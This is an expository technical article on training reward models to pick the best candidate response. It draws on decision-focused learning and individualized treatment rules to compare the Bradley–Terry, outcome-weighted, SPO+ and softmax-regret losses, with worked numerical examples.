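# Training reward models to select the best response rather than predict preferences

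## Choosing among candidate responses, and two ways to fit the scorer

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt, with higher scores for better responses. Developers of large language models build reward models mainly for training and selection. In training, reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher scores. In selection, a system generates several responses to the same prompt, scores them all and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. The set of responses from which the system chooses one or a few is called the candidate pool.

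The simplest selection method is best-of-n sampling, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as drawing n independent responses to one prompt, scoring each, and returning the one with the highest score. The score can represent human preference or, on mathematics and coding tasks, correctness. Increasing n raises the expected score of the returned response, but each extra response adds less than the one before, and every response takes computing time.

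Harm classifiers estimate whether a text is unsafe. With the sign reversed, a harm score works like a reward, so the system can return the candidate with the lowest harm score. *ExpGuard* (2026) trained its classifier on prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe. The classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) end in a sigmoid function, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and the developers then pick a threshold above which a text counts as harmful. Some classifiers return several scores. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) used the OpenAI moderation service, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, and took the highest as the harm of the response.

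In all these cases the system uses the scores to make a choice, but developers usually fit the model to predict which of two responses an annotator preferred, what rating the annotator gave, or whether a response is labelled "unsafe". The plug-in approach fits a model to predict outcomes or preferences, then chooses the option with the highest prediction. The direct approach fits the model by how good its choices are. Researchers in optimisation call this decision-focused learning, and those in causal inference call it policy learning. With perfect predictions, both approaches would choose the same response. Since no reward model predicts perfectly, it matters which errors training reduces most.

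### The Bradley–Terry loss and its free constant

Most training data for reward models consist of comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one, which, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe, is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. The usual statistical model for such data goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

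$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Developers fit the scores by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is close to zero when the winner's score is far above the loser's, and it grows as the loser's score rises above the winner's. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for fitting reward models to pairwise preferences. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind the formula. Each response has a true quality, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger sum. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic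 distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution gives a different formula.

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Take any number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone and add it to every score for that prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise* that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss, the ranking within the prompt or the best-of-n choice. If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)$, about 0.313. Adding 5 to both gives scores of 7 and 6, with the same loss and the same choice. The shift does matter when the scorer is fitted to ratings by squared error. If the annotators rated the two responses 2 and 1, the original scores fit perfectly, while the shifted ones have a summed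 squared error of 50. It also matters when a developer pools responses from many prompts and keeps the top scorers, because it raises both responses relative to those from other prompts.

The prompt still matters despite the free constant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of conciseness, which readers want more of in a summary than in creative writing. A reward model has to capture this kind of interaction because it changes the difference between two responses' scores. Only the part of the prompt's effect that raises or lowers every response's score equally cancels.

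The Bradley–Terry loss constrains the scores more than choosing a response requires. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, halving both scores doesn't change which response the system returns, but it raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.474 because the loss depends on the size of the gap as well as its sign. Sun and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward model for picking responses only needs to put them in the right order. Best-of-n requires even less, since the order among the losing candidates doesn't affect what the user sees.

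Much of a scorer's apparent accuracy can come from tracking differences between prompts, which does not help it choose among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, grade four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, which many teams would accept, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the response with the highest grade achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the grades and 81% in the reference scores. Coarse grading also contributed to the poor selection, because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct grades and two responses to the same prompt tied in about two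 thirds of comparisons. Landesberg did not train GPT-5 towards either target, so the result bears on how to evaluate a scorer for selection but leaves open how to fit one.

### Treatment rules, potential outcomes and regret

Medical statisticians faced the same decision about fitting before reward models existed. Patients respond differently to the same drug, so doctors would like to match the drug to the patient. *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules* (Qian and Murphy, 2011) defines an individualized treatment rule as a function from a patient's characteristics to the treatment that the patient should get. It calls the rule's quality its Value, which is the average outcome that would result if doctors followed the rule.

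To say what a good rule is, statisticians use potential outcomes. The potential outcome $Y(a)$ is the result that would follow if the patient received treatment $a$, whether or not that happens. A patient with two possible treatments has two potential outcomes, and the doctor observes only one of them. The best rule $d^*$ picks, for patients with characteristics $x$, the treatment with the largest expected potential outcome. The regret of any other rule $d$ is what it gives up by comparison:

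$$d^*(x) = \arg\max_a E\big[Y(a) \mid X = x\big], \qquad \text{Regret}(d) = E\big[Y(d^*(X)) - Y(d(X))\big].$$

For a candidate pool, regret is the quality of the best available response minus the quality of the one chosen. Research on best-of-n sometimes uses a broader definition. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures regret against a comparator policy, meaning another way of producing responses, so a pool of poor candidates counts as a failure even if the scorer finds the best of them. In optimisation, *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) states the training objective of decision-focused learning as the average regret over the training examples. Because averages can hide rare bad choices, *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) proposes minimising the worst tail of the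 regret instead.

Zhao, Laber and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient augmentation and relaxation learning for individualized treatment rules using observational data*, divide methods for finding a treatment rule into indirect and direct ones. An indirect method is the plug-in approach, which estimates the expected outcome of each treatment for each kind of patient and picks the treatment with the largest. Their main objection is that the outcome model determines which rules are possible. A simple rule requires a simple outcome model, which may be wrong, while a flexible outcome model may produce a rule that clinicians can't interpret. With a direct method, the statistician chooses the class of rules separately from the outcome model, then estimates the average outcome under each rule in the class and keeps the best.

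The free constant has a counterpart here. Qian and Murphy split the expected outcome $Q(x,a)$ into its average over treatments for that patient and a remainder, the treatment effect term

$$T(x,a) = Q(x,a) - E\big[Q(x,A) \mid X = x\big],$$

and the best treatment depends on $T$ alone. A patient who would recover on any drug raises every $Q(x,a)$ together, just as an easy prompt raises the quality of every response. One family of methods, A-learning, therefore models only the contrast between treatments and not the full outcome, as *Robust regression for optimal individualized treatment rules* (2016) explains.

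### Three targets for the fitted model

Fernández-Loría, Provost and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment*, who went on to compare the methods on playlists at Spotify, divide the field by what the fitted model predicts:

- Outcomes. The model estimates $\mu(x,j)$, the expected outcome for a person with characteristics $x$ under treatment $j$, and the rule takes the treatment with the largest estimate.
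- Effects. The model estimates $\tau(x,j) = \mu(x,j) - \mu(x,0)$, the gain over a baseline treatment, and the rule takes the largest gain.
- The best assignment. The model estimates $a^*(x) = \arg\max_j \tau(x,j)$ itself, usually by way of weighted classification.

Predicting outcomes and predicting effects are both plug-in approaches, while predicting the assignment is the direct approach. Reward models can be classified the same way. A model fitted to ratings predicts outcomes. A model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss predicts something close to effects, with the rival response as the baseline. A model fitted to pick the right response predicts assignments.

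The models in this list are ordered from most to least general. An outcome model can also estimate effects, by subtracting one predicted outcome from another, and assign treatments, by choosing the one with the highest predicted outcome. An effect model can assign treatments but can't predict outcomes, and an assignment model can only assign treatments. Fernández-Loría and colleagues consider this limitation a real drawback of the direct approach when a budget or legal rule depends on the predicted outcome as well as on which treatment is best.

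Suppose two responses to the same prompt have quality 0.60 and 0.55, and two scorers predict those qualities.

| | First response | Second response | Summed squared error | Response chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.60 | 0.55 | | | |
| Scorer A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.0925 | First | 0 |
| Scorer B | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.0025 | Second | 0.05 |

Scorer A misses by 0.30 and 0.05, and the squares add up to 0.0925. Scorer B misses by 0.04 and 0.03, for a total of 0.0025, so A's total is 37 times as large. But B underrates the better response and overrates the worse one by enough to reverse their order, so the system returns the worse response and loses 0.05. Scorer A's large error does no harm because it only widens the gap between the two responses. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) make the same point in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*,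 with the example of a firm that sends an offer only to customers if it would raise their chance of buying by at least 1%. Overestimating the effect on a customer who already meets that threshold doesn't change the firm's decision.

Scorer B still has the smaller error when the two scorers are judged on effects instead of outcomes. The true gap is 0.05, and A predicts 0.40 while B predicts −0.02. B also has the lower expected Bradley–Terry loss, about 0.693 against 0.708 for A, if annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes with these qualities as the true rewards. A developer choosing between only these two scorers by any of the three prediction losses would therefore keep B, which picks the wrong response.

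The example proves that better prediction can go with worse choices, but not how often this happens, or whether a model fitted directly to the choice would do better on a limited supply of noisy labels. A third scorer that predicted 0.60 and 0.55 would win on every measure, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that all three approaches reach the best assignment with enough data and a consistent method. Small prediction errors also limit the regret. To reverse two responses, the errors must together cover the gap between them, so with a pool of two the regret cannot exceed the square root of twice the summed squared error. That ceiling is 0.07 for scorer B and 0.43 for scorer A, which avoided regret only because its errors happened to fall in the harmless direction.

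### Prompts as patients, responses as treatments

Results about treatment rules carry over to reward models through the following correspondence.

| Treatment rules | Selection among responses |
|---|---|
| Patient, described by characteristics | Prompt |
| Treatment | Response |
| Outcome under a treatment | Quality of a response |
| Effect of one treatment relative to another | Difference in quality between two responses to the prompt |
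| Individualized treatment rule | Returning the highest-scoring candidate |

Liu and colleagues give statisticians a similar mapping of terms, in which the prompt is a covariate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead treat the annotator as the patient, the prompt and its two responses together as the treatment, and the preference label as the outcome. Their mapping suits asking what an annotator would say about texts the annotator has not seen. For selecting a response, the prompt has to be treated as the patient because the system cannot choose the prompt.

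The correspondence is weakest for the treatments. A trial compares a short, fixed list of treatments, and many patients take each one. Ma, Zeng and Liu (2023), in *Learning Optimal Group-structured Individualized Treatment Rules with Many Treatments*, warn that many existing methods assume two treatments or a moderate number and may deteriorate as the number grows. A language model writes new candidates for every prompt, so nearly every response is an untried treatment. Sun and colleagues show how sparse this makes the data. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, had drawn on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. But in reward-model data a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons.

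A reward model must therefore score a new text from its features, such as its length, tone or correctness, or from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Statisticians analyzing a trial usually assume that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every treatment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace this with a weaker condition, that every combination of features has some chance of appearing in the data, and note that correlated features can violate even this condition. If professional topics nearly always come with a formal tone, the data cannot separate the effect of topic from the effect of tone.

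In medicine, a direct method can output the name of a treatment from a fixed list. Candidate responses are new texts with no such list, so a reward model fitted directly for the choice must still be a function $r(x,y)$ that can score any response, and the system still picks the response with the highest score. This model differs from a plug-in reward model in its loss, and its scores need not measure how good each response is.

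Reward modelling is also easier than choosing treatments in another respect, because annotators can rate several responses to the same prompt, whereas the outcome of a treatment that a patient did not take is never known. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use HelpSteer, a public dataset containing thousands of prompts with four rated responses each. With such data, anyone can compute a scorer's regret on each prompt by subtracting the rating of the response it picks from the highest rating in the pool. The result is only as good as the ratings, and in the part of HelpSteer that they use as their main test, a single annotator rated each response on a scale from 0 to 4.

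A trial records a level for each patient, such as a symptom score after eight weeks, whereas a preference label records only which response won. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model and their assumptions about how the data arose, preference probabilities determine the difference between two rewards but not the rewards themselves. If one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two dangerous ones, with the same gap in quality within each pair, annotators' comparisons would look alike for both prompts, and best-of-n would return the better response each time. A developer who wants the system to withhold both dangerous responses needs another kind of label, such as ratings or a harm classifier's safe and unsafe labels.

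## Loss functions that train a scorer to choose

A reward model trained to choose should have low average regret over the training prompts, but regret itself is almost useless as a loss for gradient descent, the usual way of fitting a neural network. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. If the chosen response scores 0.3 higher than a better one, raising the better one's score by 0.1 changes neither the choice nor the regret. The regret changes only when the better response overtakes the chosen one, and then it jumps. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson, 2025) describes such a loss as flat almost everywhere, with gradients that are zero or undefined. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function that stands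 in for regret.

### Regret as a weighted count of mistakes

The oldest surrogates rest on an identity that turns regret into classification error. Take a trial in which each patient received one treatment $A$ and had outcome $Y$, with larger outcomes better and none negative. Let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a patient with characteristics $x$ received treatment $a$. If assignment was random given $x$ and every treatment had some chance, the average outcome under any rule $d$ is

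$$V(d) = E\left[\frac{Y}{\pi(A \mid X)}\,\mathbf{1}\{A = d(X)\}\right].$$

The average includes only patients who received the treatment the rule recommends. Among patients with characteristics $x$, these are a share $\pi(d(x) \mid x)$, and dividing their outcomes by that share makes up for the patients who received something else.

Now count the patients whose treatment differs from the rule's recommendation. Every patient either matches or does not, so

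$$E\left[\frac{Y}{\pi(A \mid X)}\,\mathbf{1}\{A \neq d(X)\}\right] = \sum_a E[Y(a)] - V(d).$$

The sum on the right is the same for every rule, so the rule with the smallest weighted error has the highest value, and any other rule's regret is exactly its weighted error minus that minimum. A statistician can therefore train a classifier to predict which treatment each patient received, weighting each mistake by the patient's outcome divided by the assignment probability. Even if treatments were assigned by coin toss, and so can't be predicted, the weights contain the information about which treatment works.

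Suppose doctors gave a tablet to 80 of 100 similar patients and an injection to the other 20, and 40 recovered on the tablet and 14 on the injection. The recovery rates are 50% and 70%. If each recovery counted once, the tablet would look better, because recommending it would misclassify the 14 patients who recovered on the injection, while recommending the injection would misclassify the 40 who recovered on the tablet. Dividing each count by the probability of being assigned that treatment gives a weighted error of 14/0.2 = 70 for recommending the tablet and 40/0.8 = 50 for recommending the injection. The difference is 20 per 100 patients, so the tablet's regret is 0.2 recoveries per patient.

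Beygelzimer and Langford (2008), in *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels*, trace these weights to Zadrozny's 2003 doctoral thesis. Their example was a website that can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another. They proved that the weighted classifier's regret equals the regret of the resulting choices. They also resampled the examples, keeping each with probability proportional to its weight, so that any ordinary classification program can do the fitting. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2012) brought the idea to medicine in *Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules Using Outcome Weighted Learning*.

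When annotators have rated every response in a candidate pool, the loss no longer includes the assignment probabilities. It is the sum of the qualities $q_i$ of the candidates that the scorer does not choose. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (Tan and Frazier, 2024) gives the case of two options, where regret is $|q_1 - q_2|$ if the scores are in the wrong order and zero otherwise. A scorer for pools of two is therefore a classifier of pairs in which each mistake is weighted by the difference in quality.

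### Outcome weighted learning and the trouble with constants

A weighted count of mistakes still moves in steps, and minimising it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Outcome weighted learning replaces each step with a hinge loss. Code the two treatments as $+1$ and $-1$, and let the rule recommend the sign of a function $f(x)$. For patients $i = 1, \dots, n$, the method minimises

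$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{y_i}{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}\,\max\big(0,\; 1 - a_i f(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert f \rVert^2.$$

The hinge term is zero when $f$ agrees with the treatment received by a margin of at least 1, and it rises linearly as agreement weakens below that margin and becomes disagreement. The last term penalises complicated functions.

Wang (2026) proves in *A General Theory of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* that replacing the step with a surrogate such as the hinge still leads to the best treatment rule under exactly the condition that makes the surrogate sound for ordinary classification. For a convex loss, the condition is a well-defined, negative slope at zero, which the hinge and logistic losses both have. The result assumes a model class that contains every function and a population with no sampling error. Outside those conditions, the choice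 of surrogate can matter a good deal.

Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, found that adding a constant to every patient's outcome can reverse the decision in a small sample. The constant should not matter, and in the population it doesn't, because it raises the weighted error of every rule by the same amount. Suppose a coin toss assigns six of ten similar patients to a tablet and four to an injection, with average outcomes of 1 and 2. The weighted totals are 6 × 1/0.5 = 12 for the tablet and 4 × 2/0.5 = 16 for the injection, so the classifier recommends the injection. Adding 10 to every outcome changes the totals to 132 and 96, and the classifier now recommends the tablet, only because more patients happened to take it. With a very large constant, the weights are nearly equal and the method learns to repeat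 whatever treatments the patients received. Analysts can't always avoid adding a constant, because the hinge version needs outcomes that are not negative.

Zhou and colleagues subtract from each outcome an estimate $g(x)$ of the average outcome for similar patients, with the two treatments weighted equally. The population identity holds for any $g(x)$, for the same reason that a reward model has a free constant for each prompt. In the example, $g$ is 1.5, the residuals are −0.5 and +0.5, and the totals are −6 and +4, so the injection wins again. Adding 10 to every outcome also raises $g$ by 10, so the residuals and totals stay the same.

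Subtracting an average makes some weights negative, and a hinge loss with negative weights is no longer convex. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a smoothed ramp loss, which is non-convex and levels off for large mistakes. Beygelzimer and Langford had already kept the weights positive by treating an outcome below the baseline as evidence for the other option, weighted by the shortfall. They used a fixed baseline of ½ for rewards between 0 and 1, which halved their bound on regret.

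### Doubly robust scores

Division by a small probability causes a different problem. A patient who had a 5% chance of a treatment and received it counts twenty times, so a few unusual patients can decide the rule. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, reduce the noise by adding an outcome model. Let $\hat\mu(x,a)$ be the predicted outcome and $\hat\pi(a \mid x)$ the estimated assignment probability. The doubly robust estimate of the potential outcome is

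$$\hat Y(x,a) = \hat\mu(x,a) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A = a\}}{\hat\pi(a \mid x)}\,\big(Y - \hat\mu(x,a)\big).$$

The estimate for each treatment starts with the model's predicted outcome. For the treatment the patient took, the estimate also adds a correction equal to the model's error on that patient divided by the probability of being assigned that treatment.

The bias of this estimate is the average product of two errors, one from each model. Let the true expected outcome be 0.7 and the prediction 0.8, and let the true probability be 0.4 and its estimate 0.5. The outcome model alone is off by 0.10. Weighting alone gives 0.7 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.56, off by 0.14. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.72, off by 0.02. If either model is right, the bias disappears. The noise falls as well, because the part of the variance that comes from weighting grows with the square of the model's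 error and not with the square of the outcome. With an outcome of 0.7, a model error of 0.1 and correct probabilities, that part is 49 times smaller. (Dudík and colleagues call the outcome model alone "the direct method", which in the vocabulary of treatment rules is the plug-in approach.)

Subtracting the estimate for one treatment from the estimate for the other turns these estimates into a training loss. The sign of the difference is the label, and its size is the weight. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, prove that a rule's value equals a constant minus its weighted error on these labels for any outcome model, provided the assignment probabilities are right. A bad outcome model adds noise but does not change which rule is best in expectation. They also derive the least noisy baseline that is the same for both treatments. When each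 treatment was equally likely, this baseline is the average outcome for that kind of patient, which is what Zhou and colleagues subtract.

The direct approach thus often includes an outcome model, but only as one component. Reward models don't need the formula when annotators have rated every candidate, since each probability is 1 and the formula returns the rating itself. It becomes useful when a log has feedback only on the response that the system showed. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) applies it to the related problem of choosing which of several language models should answer a query, using logs that cover only the model that answered. Tan and Frazier fill in the missing outcomes more simply, by pairing each logged decision with the most similar case in which the other option was taken.

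### SPO+ as a margin requirement

Researchers in optimisation started from a different problem. A delivery firm predicts travel times on every road and then computes the fastest route, so an error on a road that no sensible route uses does no harm. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, call the resulting regret the SPO loss and derive a convex upper bound on it, SPO+. With true costs $c$, predicted costs $\hat c$ and a set $S$ of possible decisions $w$,

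$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\big\{c^\top w - 2\hat c^\top w\big\} + 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) - z^*(c),$$

where $w^*(c)$ is the best decision at the true costs and $z^*(c)$ is what it costs.

To pick one of $n$ candidates, let $w$ have a 1 for the chosen candidate and 0 for the rest, let cost be quality with the sign reversed, and let predicted cost be the score with the sign reversed. Write $q^*$ and $r^*$ for the quality and score of the truly best candidate. The formula becomes

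$$\ell = \max_i \big[(q^* - q_i) - 2(r^* - r_i)\big].$$

The best candidate itself contributes zero, so the loss is never negative. It is zero exactly when

$$r^* - r_i \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}(q^* - q_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The best candidate must outscore every other candidate by at least half their true difference in quality. A candidate that is worse by 0.1 must score at least 0.05 lower, and one that is worse by 1.0 must score at least 0.5 lower. The order of the other candidates does not affect the loss, nor does any lead beyond the margin. The loss is also at least as large as the regret, because if the scorer picks candidate $i$, then $r_i$ is at least $r^*$, and the bracket for $i$ is at least $q^* - q_i$.

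Almost the same formula already existed in structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that predicts whole objects such as sequences or graphs. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) sets out a hinge loss that, with regret as the measure of error, has a 1 where SPO+ has a 2, so the best candidate must outscore each of the others by the full difference in quality. Doubling every score in this hinge loss gives SPO+. With two candidates, SPO+ is a hinge loss whose margin grows with the difference in quality between them, whereas the hinge loss in outcome weighted learning keeps the margin at 1 and varies the weight.

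The formula takes the best candidate as given, which becomes a problem with noisy labels. Imagine three answers to a mathematics question, exactly one of them correct, with chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 given everything the scorer can observe. The system should return the answer with the 0.4 chance. If the scorer gives all three the same score, the expected SPO+ loss is 1. If it gives the likeliest answer a lead of $m$, up to ½, the loss is $1 - 2m$ when that answer is correct and $1 + 2m$ when another one is, for an average of

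$$0.4(1 - 2m) + 0.6(1 + 2m) = 1 + 0.4m.$$

Scoring the most likely answer above the others by any amount raises the SPO+ loss. *Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan, 2020) proves that SPO+ can fail in this way, even with unlimited data, when no option has more than an even chance of being right. Although SPO+ is designed around the decision, it does worse here than plain prediction with squared error, whose minimum is at predictions of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Elmachtoub and Grigas had proved that SPO+ leads to the best decisions if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, but costs from labels that mark one winner meet neither condition. The failure can only occur with three or more candidates, because with two, one always has at least an even chance of being right.

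### Softmax-weighted regret and listwise losses

A smoother way round the flat regret is to pretend, during training only, that the system chooses at random with probabilities that rise with the scores. The softmax function supplies the probabilities, and a temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly they favour the top score:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}, \qquad \ell = q^* - \sum_i p_i q_i.$$

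This is the softmax-weighted regret. Since $q^*$ does not depend on the scores, minimising it is the same as maximising the expected quality $\bar q = \sum_i p_i q_i$. Tsiourvas and colleagues use it for routing queries, with doubly robust estimates in place of $q_i$, and Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues use a version for decisions that pick one option from each of several groups. The gradient of expected quality has a simple form:

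$$\frac{\partial \bar q}{\partial r_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\,p_i\,(q_i - \bar q).$$

Training raises the score of every candidate better than the current average and lowers the rest. The change is larger for candidates that are more likely to be chosen.

If a scorer gives scores of 0, 0.2 and −1 to three candidates of quality 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, the system returns the second-best candidate, for a regret of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the softmax probabilities are 0.386, 0.472 and 0.142, and the expected quality is about 0.811. The gradients of expected quality with respect to the scores are about +0.073, +0.042 and −0.115.

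So a training step also raises the score of the runner-up, even though it is the wrong choice, because its quality is above the average of 0.811. Most of the expected loss comes from the 14% chance of choosing the bad candidate. The gap between the best candidate and the runner-up closes slowly, at a rate of 0.073 − 0.042 = 0.031.

A listwise loss uses all the scores in a pool at once, while a pairwise loss uses two at a time. The most common listwise loss for picking a winner is $-\log p_*$, the negative log of the softmax probability of the best candidate. With two candidates and a temperature of 1, it equals the Bradley–Terry loss. The table gives each loss's value on the example pool and the direction in which a small step of gradient descent moves each score. The Bradley–Terry row sums the loss over all three pairs, assuming that annotators always prefer the better response.

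| Loss | Value | Best (1.0) | Runner-up (0.9) | Bad (0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted regret | 0.189 | +0.073 | +0.042 | −0.115 |
| SPO+ | 0.500 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Listwise, $-\log p_*$ | 0.951 | +0.614 | −0.472 | −0.142 |
| Bradley–Terry, three pairs | 1.375 | +0.819 | −0.318 | −0.500 |

SPO+ corrects only the pair that violates its margin the most, which here is the best candidate and the runner-up. The listwise loss lowers the runner-up's score more than three times as fast as the bad candidate's, because it uses only the identity of the best candidate and the runner-up is more likely to be chosen by mistake. That would suit a task where one answer is correct and the rest are equally useless, but when responses vary in quality, it makes the larger correction for a mistake that lowers quality by 0.1. None of the four losses removes the free constant in each prompt's scores.

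The temperature matters as much as the formula. At 0.1, the softmax puts 88% of the probability on the runner-up and almost none on the bad candidate, and the gradients are about +0.105, −0.105 and zero, which directly corrects the mistake. At 0.01, the best candidate's probability is about two in a billion, its gradient is about 0.00000002, and the loss is nearly as flat as regret. Tsiourvas and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this loss ends with all the probability on the best option, but a scorer that starts out confidently wrong can take a very long time to get there.

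Softmax-weighted regret does have an advantage with noisy labels. The expected value is a weighted sum of the quality ratings, so random errors in them average out across prompts. In the mathematics example, the loss depends only on the averages of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and it is lowest when the most likely answer has all the probability. SPO+ and $-\log p_*$ both require the best candidate to be identified first, and in a large pool with noisy ratings, the top-rated candidate is often overrated.

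### How far the Bradley–Terry loss already trains for the choice

Training a reward model on comparisons is closer to training it to choose directly than the phrase "predicting preferences" suggests. Suppose annotators prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p > 1/2$. A scorer that ranks $y_1$ higher disagrees with a random annotator with probability $1 - p$, and one that ranks $y_2$ higher disagrees with probability $p$. The wrong order therefore adds $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ to the expected pairwise error.

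We can measure quality by win rate, the chance that an annotator prefers the returned response to the other one. Returning $y_1$ wins with probability $p$ and returning $y_2$ wins with probability $1 - p$, so if $p$ is above one half, returning $y_2$ lowers the win rate by $2p - 1$, the same as the excess pairwise error. If $p$ is below one half, $y_1$ is the wrong choice, and both quantities are $|2p - 1|$. Excess pairwise error and regret in win rate are therefore equal in pools of two, so a developer who compares reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons is already comparing them by their choices.

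This is the weighted-classification identity again, with weights that come from the annotators' votes. When 90% of them prefer one response, a wrong choice has weight 0.8, and when 55% do, it has weight 0.1. The developer does not have to enter these weights, because the labels mostly agree for a one-sided pair and mostly cancel for a close one. For a score gap $s = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, the slope of the expected Bradley–Terry loss is $\sigma(s) - p$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$. At $s = 0$, the slopes for these two pairs are −0.4 and −0.05, which have the same eight-to-one ratio as the weights.

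The Bradley–Terry loss is also convex with a negative slope at zero, so it satisfies Wang's condition. A scorer trained with this loss will pick the majority's choice in every pair, given enough comparisons and the flexibility to set each pair's score gap independently. This holds even if the annotators do not behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The losses behave differently once the scorer ranks a pair correctly. For the pair with 90% agreement, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2, so training shrinks a gap of 5 even though the choice is already correct. For two candidates, softmax-weighted regret is $|2p-1|\,\sigma(-s/\tau)$ when $y_1$ is the better one, which Tan and Frazier call Empirical Soft Regret. Training on this loss never shrinks a correct lead, and the gradient approaches zero as the lead grows.

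### Where pairwise training and regret part

The equivalence holds only when quality means win rate. If 95% of annotators prefer a clean answer to one with a typing error, and 95% prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, the two comparisons carry equal weight in training, even though the second matters far more. Under the Bradley–Terry model itself, a reward difference of 3 gives a win-rate cost of 0.905 and a difference of 6 gives 0.995, so doubling the true stake raises the weight by only a tenth. A developer with ratings can correct this by multiplying each pair's loss by $|q_1 - q_2|$, the weight in the identity. *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* gives regret bounds for hinge, logistic and exponential versions of such weighted losses.

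In larger pools, pairwise accuracy is even less closely tied to choosing the best response. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and only nine include the best one. The other 36 affect the average pairwise loss but not which choice is ideal. Suppose four candidates have qualities 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A scorer that swaps only the top two orders five of the six pairs correctly but has a regret of 0.6, while one that puts the best candidate first and reverses the other three orders only three pairs correctly but has no regret. Win rate also becomes ambiguous because it depends on the opponent. Majority preferences can even form a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

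A model can still choose among many options by comparing two at a time. Beygelzimer and Langford arrange the options as a knockout tournament and train a classifier for each match. They prove that, when the data contain the outcome of only one option per case, the regret of the final choice among $n$ options is at most $n - 1$ times the classifier's regret, or seven times for eight options. They also prove that no other reduction to two-way classification can guarantee a smaller multiple in this setting.

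The gap between fitting preferences and choosing well is widest when the model cannot fit the data. For example, suppose a scorer can use only the length of a response, multiplied by a single weight $w$. In half of the training pairs, one response is 100 words longer than the other, and 80% of annotators prefer the longer one. In the other half, one response is 400 words longer, and only 40% prefer it. If $w$ is positive, the scorer always picks the longer response, which wins 60% of the time on average. If $w$ is negative, it always picks the shorter one and wins only 40% of the time, so $w$ should be positive.

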